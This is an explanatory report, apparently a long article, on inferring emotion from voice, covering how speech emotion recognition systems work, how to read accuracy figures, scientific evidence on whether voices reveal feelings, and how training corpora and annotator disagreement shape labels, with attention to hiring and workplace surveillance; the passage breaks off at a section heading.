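# Emotion Inference from Voice in Hiring, Surveillance and Other Sensitive Decisions: Evidence, Ethical Limits and Restrictions

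## What emotion inference from voice is and who uses it

Speech emotion recognition software takes a recording of a person talking and assigns it an emotion label, such as "angry" or "calm", or a score on a scale. It relies largely on how the speech sounds, such as its pitch, loudness, rhythm and timbre. Engineers have built these systems since the 1990s, and organisations have used or considered them for call centres, job interviews, cars, clinics and police work.

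### One recording, from microphone to decision

Petrushin's *Emotion Recognition Agents in Real World* describes, nearly step by step, a call-centre prototype from 2000 that the consultancy Andersen Consulting developed to sort customers' voice messages. The messages are low-quality telephone recordings. A monitoring program checks the message folder every ten seconds and passes anything new to the recognizer. The training messages ran from 15 to 90 seconds, and software cut them into chunks of one to three seconds. Short segments are still normal. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports an average utterance length of 3.59 seconds in a popular research collection of conversations.

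The software then computes features, which are numbers that summarise the sound. Petrushin started with 43 features describing pitch (how fast the vocal folds vibrate), energy (roughly, loudness), speaking rate, and formants (resonances of the throat and mouth). For most of these, the software calculated the mean, spread, minimum, maximum and range. The version that worked best used only eight features, four of them measures of pitch.

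Fifteen small neural networks each classify the sound as "agitation" or "calm", and the system uses the majority label. The labels were right about 77% of the time. Another program sorts the waiting messages by emotional content, length and other criteria, and suggests which employee should return which call.

Petrushin's "agitation" category covered anger, fear and happiness, so delighted and furious customers got the same label. Petrushin merged these emotions partly because recordings of some emotions were scarce. The merger also fits the acoustics. In *An Engineering View on Emotions and Speech*, Lee, Chaspari and colleagues (2023) note that anger and happiness both raise pitch compared with neutral speech, and that recording conditions and the words spoken confound even that finding.

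Today's systems differ mostly in the middle of the chain. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) traces a move from hand-crafted measures like Petrushin's, through networks that learn their own features from the raw waveform, to self-supervised models, which train on large amounts of unlabelled audio. HuBERT, one of the standard models, learns by predicting which cluster of sounds each masked slice of a recording belongs to, as *EmoSLLM* (2025) explains. Engineers then train an emotion classifier on the model's internal numbers, which takes far fewer labelled clips than training one from scratch.

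These learned representations usually score better than hand-crafted features but are harder to dispute. A rejected applicant could in principle challenge a measurement of average pitch, but can do little about hundreds of unnamed numbers. Learned representations also mix tone with content. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) reports that encoders such as Whisper, which were trained on speech paired with text, lean towards the literal meaning of the words.

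The system outputs a label or a score, sometimes with a confidence value. In the 2018 survey *Speech Emotion Recognition*, Schuller considered a confidence value mandatory in any application, but found that hardly anyone had studied how to produce a meaningful one beyond the classifier's own output. Then either a person reads the result or a program acts on it.

### What the labels refer to

"The speaker's emotion" can mean three things. Felt emotion is what the speaker feels, expressed emotion is what the speaker displays or intends to display, and perceived emotion is what listeners think they hear. If a call-centre worker is furious with a caller but puts on a warm voice, and a colleague thinks the worker sounds bored, then the felt emotion is fury, the expressed emotion is warmth and the perceived emotion is boredom.

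Most systems learn to recognize perceived emotion. Latif, Ali and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* that human annotators label most training data from their own impressions. Schuller described recognizing a person's actual, inner emotion as a "moonshot challenge", for which the field would first need a way to measure what the person feels. An "angry" label therefore means only that people like the annotators would probably call the clip angry. Whether it also indicates what the speaker feels is disputed.

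The form of the label varies too. A system that uses emotion categories must choose from a short fixed list, such as angry, happy, sad and neutral, even if none of them fits the speaker. A system that uses dimensional ratings scores speech on continuous scales, usually valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). Anger and fear both have low valence and high arousal, so dominance helps to tell them apart. Schuller notes that arousal is easy to detect from the sound of speech, but valence is easier to detect from the words, which is another reason a voice-only system may confuse rage with delight.

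Acted speech is performed on request to display an emotion, such as when an actor reads "the train leaves at nine" as if terrified. Spontaneous speech comes from people talking for their own purposes, such as a passenger complaining about a missed train. Petrushin's prototype was trained on speech from 18 amateur actors, although its intended users were real customers.

### How to read an accuracy figure

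A small listening test shows how the usual measures work. In *Recognizing Emotion in Speech* (1996), Dellaert, Polzin and Waibel played one person 200 acted clips from a single speaker, 50 for each of four emotions, and asked which emotion each clip portrayed. The counts below come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Emotion acted | Heard as happy | Heard as sad | Heard as angry | Heard as afraid | Recall | F1 |
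|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 44 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.84 |
| Sad | 1 | 40 | 3 | 6 | 80% | 0.81 |
| Angry | 2 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 96% | 0.91 |
| Afraid | 8 | 7 | 3 | 32 | 64% | 0.71 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the listener, or a system, finds. For anger, it is 48 out of 50. A false positive is a clip wrongly given a label. The listener labeled 56 clips angry, and eight of them were false positives. Precision is the share of clips given a label that are labeled correctly, here 48 out of 56, or 86%. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all categories, here 0.82.

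Averaging in this way matters when an emotion is rare. If 20 of 1,000 calls are angry, a program that labels every call "not angry" is right 98% of the time but never detects anger, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.5. A system with the listener's error rates for anger would catch 19 of the 20 angry callers but also flag about 52 of the 980 others, so nearly three in four flagged callers would not be angry. A deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system on people, might not realise this from a brochure that reports 96% recall.

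According to Lee and colleagues, researchers in the field more often report unweighted average recall, the mean of the recall column. For dimensional ratings they use the concordance correlation coefficient, which reaches 1 when predicted and human scores agree perfectly. All of these figures also depend on whose voices are in the test. In a speaker-independent test, none of the speakers appear in the training recordings. This kind of test is the relevant one for hiring, because an applicant's voice is normally new to the system.

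### Neighbouring technologies

Transcription turns speech into text, and anyone can check the result by replaying the recording. Sentiment analysis rates text as positive or negative. If a customer says "Oh, wonderful, thank you so much" through gritted teeth, the transcript will be correct and sentiment analysis will probably rate it positive, because only the sound of the voice indicates that the customer doesn't mean it. In NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, an interview with the media scholar Edward Kang, Kang makes this distinction between words and sound when discussing Moxie, a toy robot whose microphone picks up speech but whose software appears to analyse the words a child chooses.

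Detecting stress, deception, fatigue or illness from voice is different from detecting emotion. A person can be under stress while cheerful. Deception means knowingly saying something false, and an honest person may sound terrified. Fatigue and illness are physical conditions, and a doctor can check for many illnesses by other means. A system that labels emotions well would still need separate evidence that it can detect each of these.

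Products and research still blur these distinctions. Many systems combine sound with a transcript, so a "voice" score partly reflects the speaker's words. The Handy Truster, a gadget from around 2000 that Schuller identifies as the first hardware product in the area, was claimed to detect both stress and deception. Latif and colleagues list fatigue, stress, happiness and job performance together as things employers monitor with emotion recognition.

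Schuller warns that tiredness, a cold or alcohol also changes the voice. Lee and colleagues report that people with Parkinson's disease often speak with flat pitch and loudness, which listeners can mistake for sadness. Depression tends to make speech quieter, slower and more monotonous. An employer who asks only for an emotion score may therefore receive signs of a medical condition mislabelled as emotion.

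### From the piano teacher to the speech language model

Psychologists were studying pitch in simulated emotion by the 1930s, and Schuller dates the first patent on automatic recognition to 1978. Rosalind Picard of MIT gave the wider field its name. In her 1995 report *Affective Computing*, she defined the term as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions" and described the face and the voice as the most widely acknowledged channels of expression. One of the report's main examples is a computer piano teacher that slows down when the pupil gets frustrated.

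Picard assumed that the computer would learn one person's habits, so it would not need a theory of expression that held for everybody, and that it would show that person what it had inferred. These assumptions often do not hold in later uses. When an employer scores applicants, the system has not learned their individual habits, and the score goes to the employer.

Schuller calls the 1996 study by Dellaert and colleagues arguably the first research paper on recognizing emotion from speech. Five speakers performed 50 short sentences in each of four emotions, plus a natural reading, and the classifiers used only pitch. The best classifier mislabelled 20.5% of clips, while the one human listener mislabelled 18%. Dellaert and colleagues stressed that the study was a pilot and its results were speaker-dependent.

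Business interest followed within a few years. Petrushin focused the Andersen project on what emotion recognition could do for companies. He proposed live feedback to call-centre supervisors and obtained a patent, *Voice messaging system that organizes voice messages based on detected emotion*. Academic groups began competing on shared test data in 2009. Even so, Schuller wrote in 2018 that the public had encountered surprisingly little of the technology in everyday life.

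Speech language models, which are large language models that accept audio and answer questions about it in text, may change that. *EmoSLLM* describes SALMONN, which joins audio encoders to a language model and is trained on tasks including transcription, music captioning and emotion recognition. *Unsupervised Emotion Pattern Discovery in Long-Form Speech via Acoustic Clustering* (2026) mentions another design, which first turns tone, pitch and intensity into written descriptions.

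In *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*, Google Cloud advertises "Affective Dialog", a feature that lets its commercial voice model respond to users' emotional expressions. The model became generally available on 12 December 2025, and Google Cloud lists its retirement date as 13 December 2026. An organisation that adopts a general assistant with such a feature may acquire emotion inference without having sought it.

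### Who uses it, and when the decision is sensitive

The main uses, some established and some still proposals, are these:

- **Recruitment.** Latif and colleagues report that employers screen interview candidates with emotion recognition, a term that in their survey covers faces and bodies as well as voices.
- **Monitoring staff and customers.** Kang studied call centres where software rates whether operators sound pleasant enough, and where good ratings can bring a bonus. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, gives the tracking of call-centre workers' anger by webcam and voice as an example of what EU law forbids. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* adds the emotional tone of hybrid video meetings.
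- **Security and policing.** Proposed tasks include spotting threats of violence and detecting lies or fraud.
- **Health.** Researchers work on tracking depression and bipolar disorder through smartphone recordings, and on screening for Parkinson's disease and autism.
- **Cars.** Manufacturers want to know when a driver is tired, stressed or inattentive.
- **Voice assistants, toys and games.** Here the software adjusts a reply or a storyline.

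Kang also found proposals to use voice analysis to predict loan defaults and to match people on dating apps. To Kang's knowledge, voice-based systems had not spread widely in finance, recruiting or medicine. This seems to conflict with Latif and colleagues' account of hiring, though their broader definition may explain the difference. The Dutch data protection authority has found emotion recognition in customer service, smartwatches and language models, and called it "dubious and risky", as MLex reported in *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025).

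A sensitive decision is one that affects a person's job, money, liberty, education, health care or access to services. The term refers to how the output is used, whatever the software. Petrushin's research also produced a game in which a player competes with the computer to name the emotion in a clip, and a wrong answer loses a point or two. In the call centres that Kang studied, a wrong score can reduce a worker's pay.

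Sorting callers by inferred irritation seems minor when it moves a shopper up a callback queue, but on a benefits or medical line it would decide who gets help first. A caller who speaks flatly because of illness could wait behind one who shouts. The speaker's position also matters, because an applicant or employee often cannot refuse the recording without risking the job and may never see the score.

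## Whether a voice reveals what a person feels

An "angry" label predicts what listeners would hear in an applicant's voice. How well it indicates that the applicant is angry depends on how feelings shape voices. Psychologists disagree about that and about what an emotion is. As Kang told NYU Steinhardt, the word "emotion" may refer to a personal experience, a physiological response, a set of brain modes or some mixture of these.

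### What four theories predict about voices

Basic emotion theory holds that a few emotions, such as anger, fear, happiness and sadness, are universal and have characteristic signals. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, give an evolutionary argument for why this would apply to voices. Escaping a predator or competing for food sets off bodily changes that prepare a person to act, and these changes alter breathing, the vibration of the vocal folds and articulation. Strong fear should therefore sound similar in everyone. A machine could use this theory to read felt emotion only if each emotion had a distinct sound that appeared when a person felt it and seldom otherwise, even when people tried to hide or fake their feelings. The theory suits engineers because it supplies a short list of labels. But Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition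 and Sentiment Analysis*, notes that many of its tenets have been discredited or questioned, largely because of research on faces.

Appraisal theory holds that emotions arise from how a person evaluates a situation, for instance as a threat or an insult. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri point out in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions to speech prosody* that a slightly different evaluation can turn an urge to flee into an urge to fight. Two applicants who hear the same question may therefore feel and sound quite different. Software would have to infer the evaluation from the sound, which is hard without knowing what the interviewer asked.

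On dimensional accounts, feelings are positions on scales such as valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is), and the voice may convey only those positions, or arousal alone. A machine could then infer what a speaker feels if the sound of the voice varied reliably with felt valence and arousal, but it would report a position on those scales rather than a named emotion such as anger.

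Psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain builds emotions from past experience and signals from the body. It denies that specific emotions are hard-wired to specific expressions, so expressions should vary widely between situations, people and cultures. To infer emotions, software would need detailed information about the individual and the situation, as Picard's piano teacher would have had about its pupil.

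Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri distinguish four properties that a link between sound and emotion can have. Reliability means that the same emotion produces the same acoustic features. Specificity means that a pattern of features points to only one emotion. Generalisability means that the link properly accounts for differences between populations. Validity means that the speaker is actually in that emotional state, so a claim to read felt emotion is a claim about validity. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri studied the first three but left out validity because they saw no straightforward way to estimate it.

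### How consistent the link is

The researchers used 3,252 minutes of speech with a known intended emotion, from 432 speakers around the world. They reduced the acoustic measurements to seven factors, including loudness, voice quality and pitch variation, and fitted statistical models that classified the speech as one of six emotions or "neutral". The models also estimated how much of each prediction came from a pattern common to all speakers, and how much from the speaker's culture, sex and individual habits.

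Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri report that the common pattern contributed only 20–25% of the prediction. Individual differences contributed the most for every emotion except surprise. Links between sound and emotion were fairly steady within one collection of recordings but often changed between collections. When tested on new speakers, a simple version of the model had an average recall of 22.7%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A standard classifier did only slightly better, at 25.5%, although van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri built their model to study the link between sound and emotion rather than to maximize accuracy.

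The result is more surprising because many of these recordings were acted. If actors rely on shared stereotypes, the common pattern should have been large.

Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024), in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, reviewed research since 1996 on prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, timing and timbre of speech. They had hoped to describe how each emotion sounds but found too little agreement between studies, and they call the idea of an acoustic signature for every emotional state "illusory". Part of the difficulty is that one vocal feature can suggest several emotions. In the 1996 study from which their review starts, listeners tended to choose panic, elation or hot anger when a voice was high, and sadness, shame or anxiety when it was quiet. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues also point out that researchers often ask a small panel to identify the recorded emotions and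 then discard the clips that the panel gets wrong, which leaves clips that are more uniform than the speech people actually produced.

### Listening to posed and spontaneous speech

Juslin and colleagues wanted to know whether results from actors' voices carry over to real life. They gathered 1,877 single-sentence clips from 23 collections in five European languages. Six raters scored the emotional intensity of each clip from 0 to 4. The average was 1.38, and 781 clips scored 1 or less, which Juslin and colleagues treated as not emotional. So even collections made for emotion research contain a lot of speech with hardly any audible emotion.

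In the first experiment, 32 students heard 117 posed and spontaneous clips of similar intensity and rated how genuine each emotion sounded, again from 0 to 4. Spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and posed clips 2.66. The listeners evidently heard a difference, but on average they still leaned towards believing the posed clips, which scored well above the midpoint of 2.

An acoustic comparison of 428 clips found modest differences in how emotion affects the sound of posed and spontaneous speech. The effect differed on five of 13 measures in low-intensity clips and on three in medium-intensity clips. Such limited differences count against the view that only actors give emotions distinct sounds.

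The last experiment is the most relevant to software. Seventeen students heard 60 spontaneous clips and labeled each with one of eight emotions or "other". On average, 72% of listeners chose the most popular label for high-intensity clips, compared with 58% for medium-intensity and 46% for low-intensity clips. Juslin and colleagues compare the 72% with a chance level of 11%, which is somewhat too low because the most popular label is identified only after the votes are counted. If 17 people chose at random among nine options, the most popular option would get about 23% of the votes, which is still far below 72%.

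Some of the extra agreement on intense clips may have come from what the speakers said. Raters had also scored how much the wording of each clip revealed about the speaker's emotion, and for the spontaneous clips this score rose with intensity, from 0.65 to 1.29 to 1.52 on a scale from 0 to 4. The listeners understood Swedish and English very well, though not French or German.

Juslin and colleagues could not calculate how often the listeners were right, because for many clips nobody knew which emotion the speaker was supposed to be expressing. The 72% measures how much listeners agreed on the emotion they perceived. It supports the claim that strong spontaneous speech gives different listeners the same impression, but it does not show whether that impression was correct.

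A 2019 study by Cowen and colleagues suggests that these impressions can be quite fine-grained. According to Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues, the study used 2,519 speech samples from 100 actors in five cultures and found acoustic features that tracked 12 categories or dimensions of emotion. This counts against the view that voices convey only arousal, and it makes a list of four labels look crude. But because the speakers were actors, the result concerns how many emotions people can portray and recognise, which may be more than they reveal when they are not acting.

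### Listening across cultures

*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 37 studies of voices, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. People recognised a wide variety of emotions across cultures at better than chance. They did better with speakers from their own culture, which researchers call the in-group advantage, and worse as the cultural distance grew. An earlier meta-analysis, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), was not limited to voices and also found both better-than-chance recognition across cultures and an in-group advantage. It found, too, that members of majority groups were poorer at judging members of minority groups than the reverse.

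Vocal expression of emotion is therefore partly shared across cultures and partly local, which fits neither a strict version of basic emotion theory nor the idea that expression is pure convention. Listeners can also all do better than chance and still differ widely in accuracy. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, tested 24 Canadian and 23 Chinese listeners on nonsense sentences, such as "I nestered the flugs", which speakers of English, Mandarin and Hindi had performed with one of four emotions. On a score that has a maximum of 1 and corrects for overusing a label, the Canadians reached 0.77 for English, 0.53 for Mandarin and 0.40 for Hindi. The Chinese listeners reached 0.78 for Mandarin, 0.62 for English and 0.44 for Hindi. The Hindi clips were harder for native listeners too. Mild happiness, which is roughly what many applicants try to convey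 in an interview, was the emotion each group recognised least well in the other's language. Canadians scored 0.23 on it in Mandarin, and Chinese listeners scored 0.29 in English.

Zhang and Pell then asked both groups how intense each speaker's display was and how intensely the speaker actually felt the emotion. They expected the Canadians to assume that speakers felt less than they showed. Instead, both groups judged the feelings to be as strong as the display or stronger, especially for highly aroused negative emotions, even though the speakers were performing nonsense on request. People seem to readily infer that someone who sounds angry is angry, even when they have little reason to.

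### Intense voices without context

An actor's feelings are unknown, and so are those of most people in spontaneous recordings. Knowing what has just happened to a speaker helps somewhat, since it is fairly safe to assume that someone who has just won the lottery is happy.

Aschaiek (2022), in *What Your Voice Reveals—or Doesn't Reveal—About Your Feelings*, describes an experiment by the psychologists Doron Atias and Hillel Aviezer. Two hundred listeners heard the vocal reactions of 153 Israeli lottery winners, whose prizes ranged from about US$5,000 to $130,000, and rated each voice from extremely negative to extremely positive. They rated the winners of smaller sums as positive and the winners of larger sums as negative. When amateur actors performed the same scene, they produced the sound that people expect from a big winner, and listeners rated every win as positive.

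Atias, Todorov and colleagues (2019), in *Loud and unclear*, found that listeners similarly confused the cries of people in joyful reunions with those of people in frightening encounters, and more so as the cries became more intense. Visual context resolved the confusion. In *Do nonlinear vocal phenomena signal negative valence or high emotion intensity?*, context also changed how pleasant listeners found screams. They rated pleasantness at 75% on a scale from 0 to 100% when they believed the person had won a lottery, and at 27% for the same screams when they believed a ghost was chasing the person.

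These results seem to conflict with those of Juslin and colleagues, whose listeners agreed more as intensity rose. Holz, Larrouy-Maestri and Poeppel (2021) offer a way to reconcile the two findings in *The paradoxical role of emotional intensity in the perception of vocal affect*. They used laughs, cries, moans and screams at four levels of intensity, each expressing one of six states (anger, fear, pain, pleasure, surprise or triumph). One group of 30 listeners named the emotion, and another group of 30 rated arousal.

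| Intensity of the sound | Named the intended emotion (chance 17%) | Got positive or negative right (chance 50%) | Average arousal rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 73% | 3.6 |
| Moderate | 54% | 74% | 4.3 |
| Strong | 58% | 76% | 5.1 |
| Peak | 43% | 68% | 5.8 |

Listeners recognize emotions more accurately as intensity increases to strong, but less accurately at peak intensity. For positive sounds at peak intensity, they identified the valence correctly only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Perceived arousal keeps rising with intensity, even at the peak.

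Evidence from lottery winners has limited relevance to hiring because people don't scream in job interviews, though it is more relevant to emergency calls and police work. Interviews mostly involve mild emotion, which was also harder to recognise than strong emotion. Typically, fewer than half of Juslin's listeners agreed on a label for it.

### From a raised voice to a feeling

Suppose an applicant's voice gets louder and higher when the interviewer asks about leaving a previous job. Someone reading the voice-analysis score has to make several inferences to conclude that the applicant is an angry person.

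1. **The voice has risen.** This is a measurement, but it needs a baseline. Someone who always talks loudly, or who has moved closer to the microphone, may look like someone who has just raised their voice.
2. **The applicant sounds angry.** This is a prediction about listeners. It may be right, though listeners from the applicant's own culture might hear emphasis or enthusiasm instead.
3. **The applicant is displaying anger.** The applicant may be trying to sound confident, or to be heard over traffic.
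4. **The applicant feels angry.** The cause could also be nerves, a cold, or relief at having a good answer ready.
5. **The applicant is hostile or copes badly with pressure.** Even real anger may be aimed at a former employer who withheld wages, and it may pass in ten seconds.

Agreement between annotators supports only the second step. Adding more annotators would measure their shared impression more precisely, but it would not give better evidence of what the applicant feels.

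Inferring emotion from voice also fails because the same feeling can sound many ways. One furious applicant shouts, another goes quiet, and a third speaks in a warm, even voice to be polite or to get the job. A system that identifies anger by raised voices will miss the last two.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants feel angry at the question, and that half of them raise their voices. Of the other 950, one in ten raises their voice for some other reason. A detector that identified every raised voice correctly would flag 25 angry applicants and 95 who are not angry. A flagged applicant would have a 21% chance of being angry, compared with 5% for all applicants. The flag therefore adds information, but most flagged applicants would not be angry, even with perfect detection of raised voices.

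In general, the odds that a person has a feeling after we hear the sound equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio, which is how common the sound is among people who have the feeling divided by how common it is among people who don't. Here the ratio is five. Context can change either the starting odds or the ratio. If the interviewer has just insulted the applicant, so that anger was already 50% likely, the same raised voice increases the chance to 83%. On a bad phone line, where angry and calm people speak up equally often, the ratio falls to one and a raised voice carries no information about anger. Software that receives only a few seconds of sound cannot distinguish these situations.

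*Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis of patent applications for emotion recognition at work. Many of the applications treat the output as the truth about a person's internal state, good enough to inform hiring, firing or a call to the police.

### What voices do carry

The voice still gives some information about what a person feels. Every listening study above found recognition or agreement above chance, at least below peak intensity, and even the lottery listeners correctly heard the smaller wins as good news. Juslin and colleagues note that tone of voice may be the most common way people infer each other's emotions in daily life. They consider such inferences "far from perfect" but right often enough to be useful.

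The case that a voice reveals feeling is strongest for arousal. Strong activation changes the muscles and breathing that produce speech, so there is a physical reason to expect a link. In the experiments by Holz and colleagues, listeners' judgments tracked the intended intensity even when they misidentified the emotion. A claim such as "this caller sounds much more agitated than a minute ago" is therefore fairly well supported, and it might justify a supervisor in joining the call. It doesn't establish whether the caller is angry, frightened or in pain. Nor does it establish that the caller feels agitated, since Holz's listeners were tracking the intensity expressed in the recordings.

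People's everyday reliance on voices supports machine inference less than it seems to. A friend who thinks someone sounds annoyed usually knows the person and what happened that morning, and can ask and accept the answer "No, I've just got a cold." Voice-only scoring is done without that background or the speaker's correction. It is also trained to match listeners who, if Zhang and Pell are right, tend to mistake performed emotion for real feeling.

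Mohammad, whose guidance is mainly about text but covers emotion recognition generally, accepts that machines can infer some small aspect of people's emotions well enough to be useful. But Mohammad also says that such systems should not claim to determine anyone's emotional state from an utterance, and that inferences about groups are more reliable than inferences about individuals. A cold, an accent or a bad line can distort the result for a single applicant answering one question. These effects largely cancel out when a company compares how agitated thousands of callers sound before and after a change to its billing system, provided they were equally common in both periods.

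## How training data reduce emotion to a few labels

Emotion recognition software learns from short recordings, each with a label, and it can learn only the distinctions between those labels.

### From a recording to a training example

People who build a training collection, or corpus, of speech can hire actors, in which case the label is often just the emotion the script called for. For EMO-DB, a German corpus from 1999, ten actors spoke the same ten sentences in seven emotional categories, which produced 535 clips, according to *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026). When a system is trained on some of these actors and tested on others, the test sentences therefore still appear in its training data. RAVDESS is a similar English corpus with 24 professional actors, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) notes. Its actors perform emotions at normal and strong intensity.

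Dataset builders can also use speech that people recorded for some other purpose. Nobody knows what emotion these speakers felt or meant to show, so listeners supply the labels. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025) describes the best-known dataset of this kind, which has over 400 hours of audio. At least five crowdworkers hear each clip, choose its main emotion from a list of eight or select "other", and score arousal, valence and dominance from 1 to 7.

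Found speech is also a selective sample of talk. The builders of MSP-Podcast used machine learning to search podcasts for emotional passages, as *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) explains. In *Switchboard-Affect* (2025), Romana, Narain and colleagues call podcast speech "pseudo-acted" because speakers may exaggerate or otherwise adjust the emotion they express.

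IEMOCAP, the corpus researchers use most, lies somewhere in between. Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) filmed seven professional actors and three drama students, in pairs, performing short plays and improvising. In one improvised scene, an airline offers a furious passenger $50 for a lost bag. In another, someone who has looked for work for three years is losing hope. A director tried to keep the actors from caricaturing the emotions. The corpus contains about 12 hours of dialogue.

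Three listeners then labelled each turn in the dialogue. Busso and Narayanan explain in *The expression and perception of emotions* (2008) that these listeners watched the videos in order, so they could use the actors' faces and the earlier conversation. A voice-only system trained on IEMOCAP has to reproduce their judgments from much less information. Only six listeners took part in all, and Busso and Narayanan's counts imply that three of them supplied 93% of the ratings for the improvised scenes.

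### What happens when listeners disagree

In an example from *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), one of five listeners hears a clip as neutral, two as angry, two as sad and none as happy. Dividing each count by five gives the distribution 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0, which preserves their disagreement.

Most researchers want a single label instead. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2025) describes the two usual ways to get one. The majority rule requires a label to receive more than half of the votes, while the plurality rule requires only that it receive more votes than any other label. In this example anger and sadness tie, so neither rule produces a label and the researchers discard the clip. If the listener who chose "neutral" had chosen "angry", both rules would have labeled the clip "angry" and dropped the two votes for sadness.

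Chou calculated how much these rules discard from several English corpora, including CREMA-D, with 91 actors, and MSP-IMPROV, in which 12 actors perform dialogues.

| Corpus | Clips lost, majority rule | Clips lost, plurality rule | Individual ratings lost, plurality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 31% | 25% | 46% |
| MSP-Podcast | 45% | 20% | 49% |
| CREMA-D | 36% | 9% | 41% |
| MSP-IMPROV | 9% | 5% | 26% |

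One discarded IEMOCAP clip had two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness. All five votes were for negative emotions, and a call-centre supervisor would probably want to know about a caller who sounded like that.

Researchers usually drop such clips from the test data too, and Chou argues that this makes the tests easier than real use. An employer's software will still produce a label or score for an applicant whose voice would have divided the annotators.

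Researchers then shorten the list of labels. IEMOCAP's listeners could choose from ten, but Zhang and colleagues follow common practice and use a version with four labels, which keeps 5,531 of the 10,039 clips. Frustration is among the labels dropped, although Busso and colleagues had included it because they thought it mattered for applications.

### Measuring agreement

Two annotators can agree often just because one label is very common. Suppose each of them labels 70 of 100 clips "neutral" and 30 "angry", and they agree on 80 clips. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 58, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

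kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is the equivalent measure for larger groups of annotators.

*Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 for MSP-Podcast and 0.48 for IEMOCAP. Busso and Narayanan got an average of only about 0.28 for IEMOCAP's improvised scenes with all ten labels. Kappa depends on which clips and labels the researchers count, so a single figure for a corpus can mislead. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) gives a more direct count. All three annotators agreed on 24% of IEMOCAP's clips, two of the three agreed on 51%, and the remaining 25% had no single most common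 label.

Some of this disagreement is probably carelessness. Chou notes that crowdworkers may lack interest in the task, and that the builders of MSP-Podcast exclude people who persistently disagree with the others. But Chou also argues that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in how people hear emotion. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) supports this view with evidence from a field that works largely from transcripts. When five annotators relabelled utterances from standard test collections, usually only two or three agreed, and agreement was lowest for the rarer emotions.

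The speakers also disagree with the listeners. Six of IEMOCAP's actors later labelled their own improvised scenes. Their labels matched the listeners' majority label 60% of the time, while individual listeners matched it 79% of the time. That comparison favours the listeners, because their votes determined the majority label. So Busso and Narayanan also measured how agreement (kappa) changed when they added one more person's labels. Adding an actor lowered it in all six cases, whereas adding a listener raised it in four of six. The actors also evidently found the list of labels too short more often than the listeners did. They chose "other" for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the listeners, and wrote in words such as "irritation" and "curious".

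### What researchers train and test on

Wong and colleagues examined how well the data used in research match its aims. They found 7,486 papers through the search engine Semantic Scholar, kept the 959 from popular venues, and drew a random sample of 108 spread across years and venues. They removed 20 that were mainly about something else and coded the remaining 88 by stated motivation, corpus and emotions studied. Three of them worked through a first batch together to agree on the coding scheme, but only one person coded each remaining paper.

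IEMOCAP appeared in 41% of the papers, EMO-DB in 17% and RAVDESS in 9%. Three other corpora appeared in 7% each: MSP-IMPROV, SUSAS (speech under stress) and RECOLA (spontaneous speech from people working together remotely). Nearly two thirds of the papers used at least one of these six corpora, and 35% used no others. IEMOCAP's share rose to almost 60% in 2016–2024, while data researchers collected for their own purposes became rarer.

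The papers concentrated just as heavily on a few emotion labels. Angry appeared in 76% of papers, neutral in 73%, sad in 67% and happy in 66%. The next most common, fearful, appeared in only 31%, and frustrated in 3%. Wong and colleagues found no clear sign that the four most common labels suited the papers' aims better than the other available labels.

The mismatch is clearest in health care. Sixteen papers cited health care, almost always mental health, as a motivation. Three used only data the researchers had collected themselves and two used SUSAS, but the other 11 relied almost entirely on acted speech, and an actor trying to sound sad provides little evidence of how a depressed patient sounds.

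Wong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have a good reason to reuse the same corpora, because it lets them compare a new method directly with older ones. Such comparisons help show which of two algorithms labels IEMOCAP better, but a clinic or an employer needs to know whether either one works on its own patients or applicants.

The survey covers academic papers, but vendors may train on other recordings, which outsiders often cannot check. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* points out that the makers of emotion2vec, a family of speech emotion models, have not documented how much of the 262 hours of emotional speech used to train them was acted.

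### Whose judgment supplies the labels

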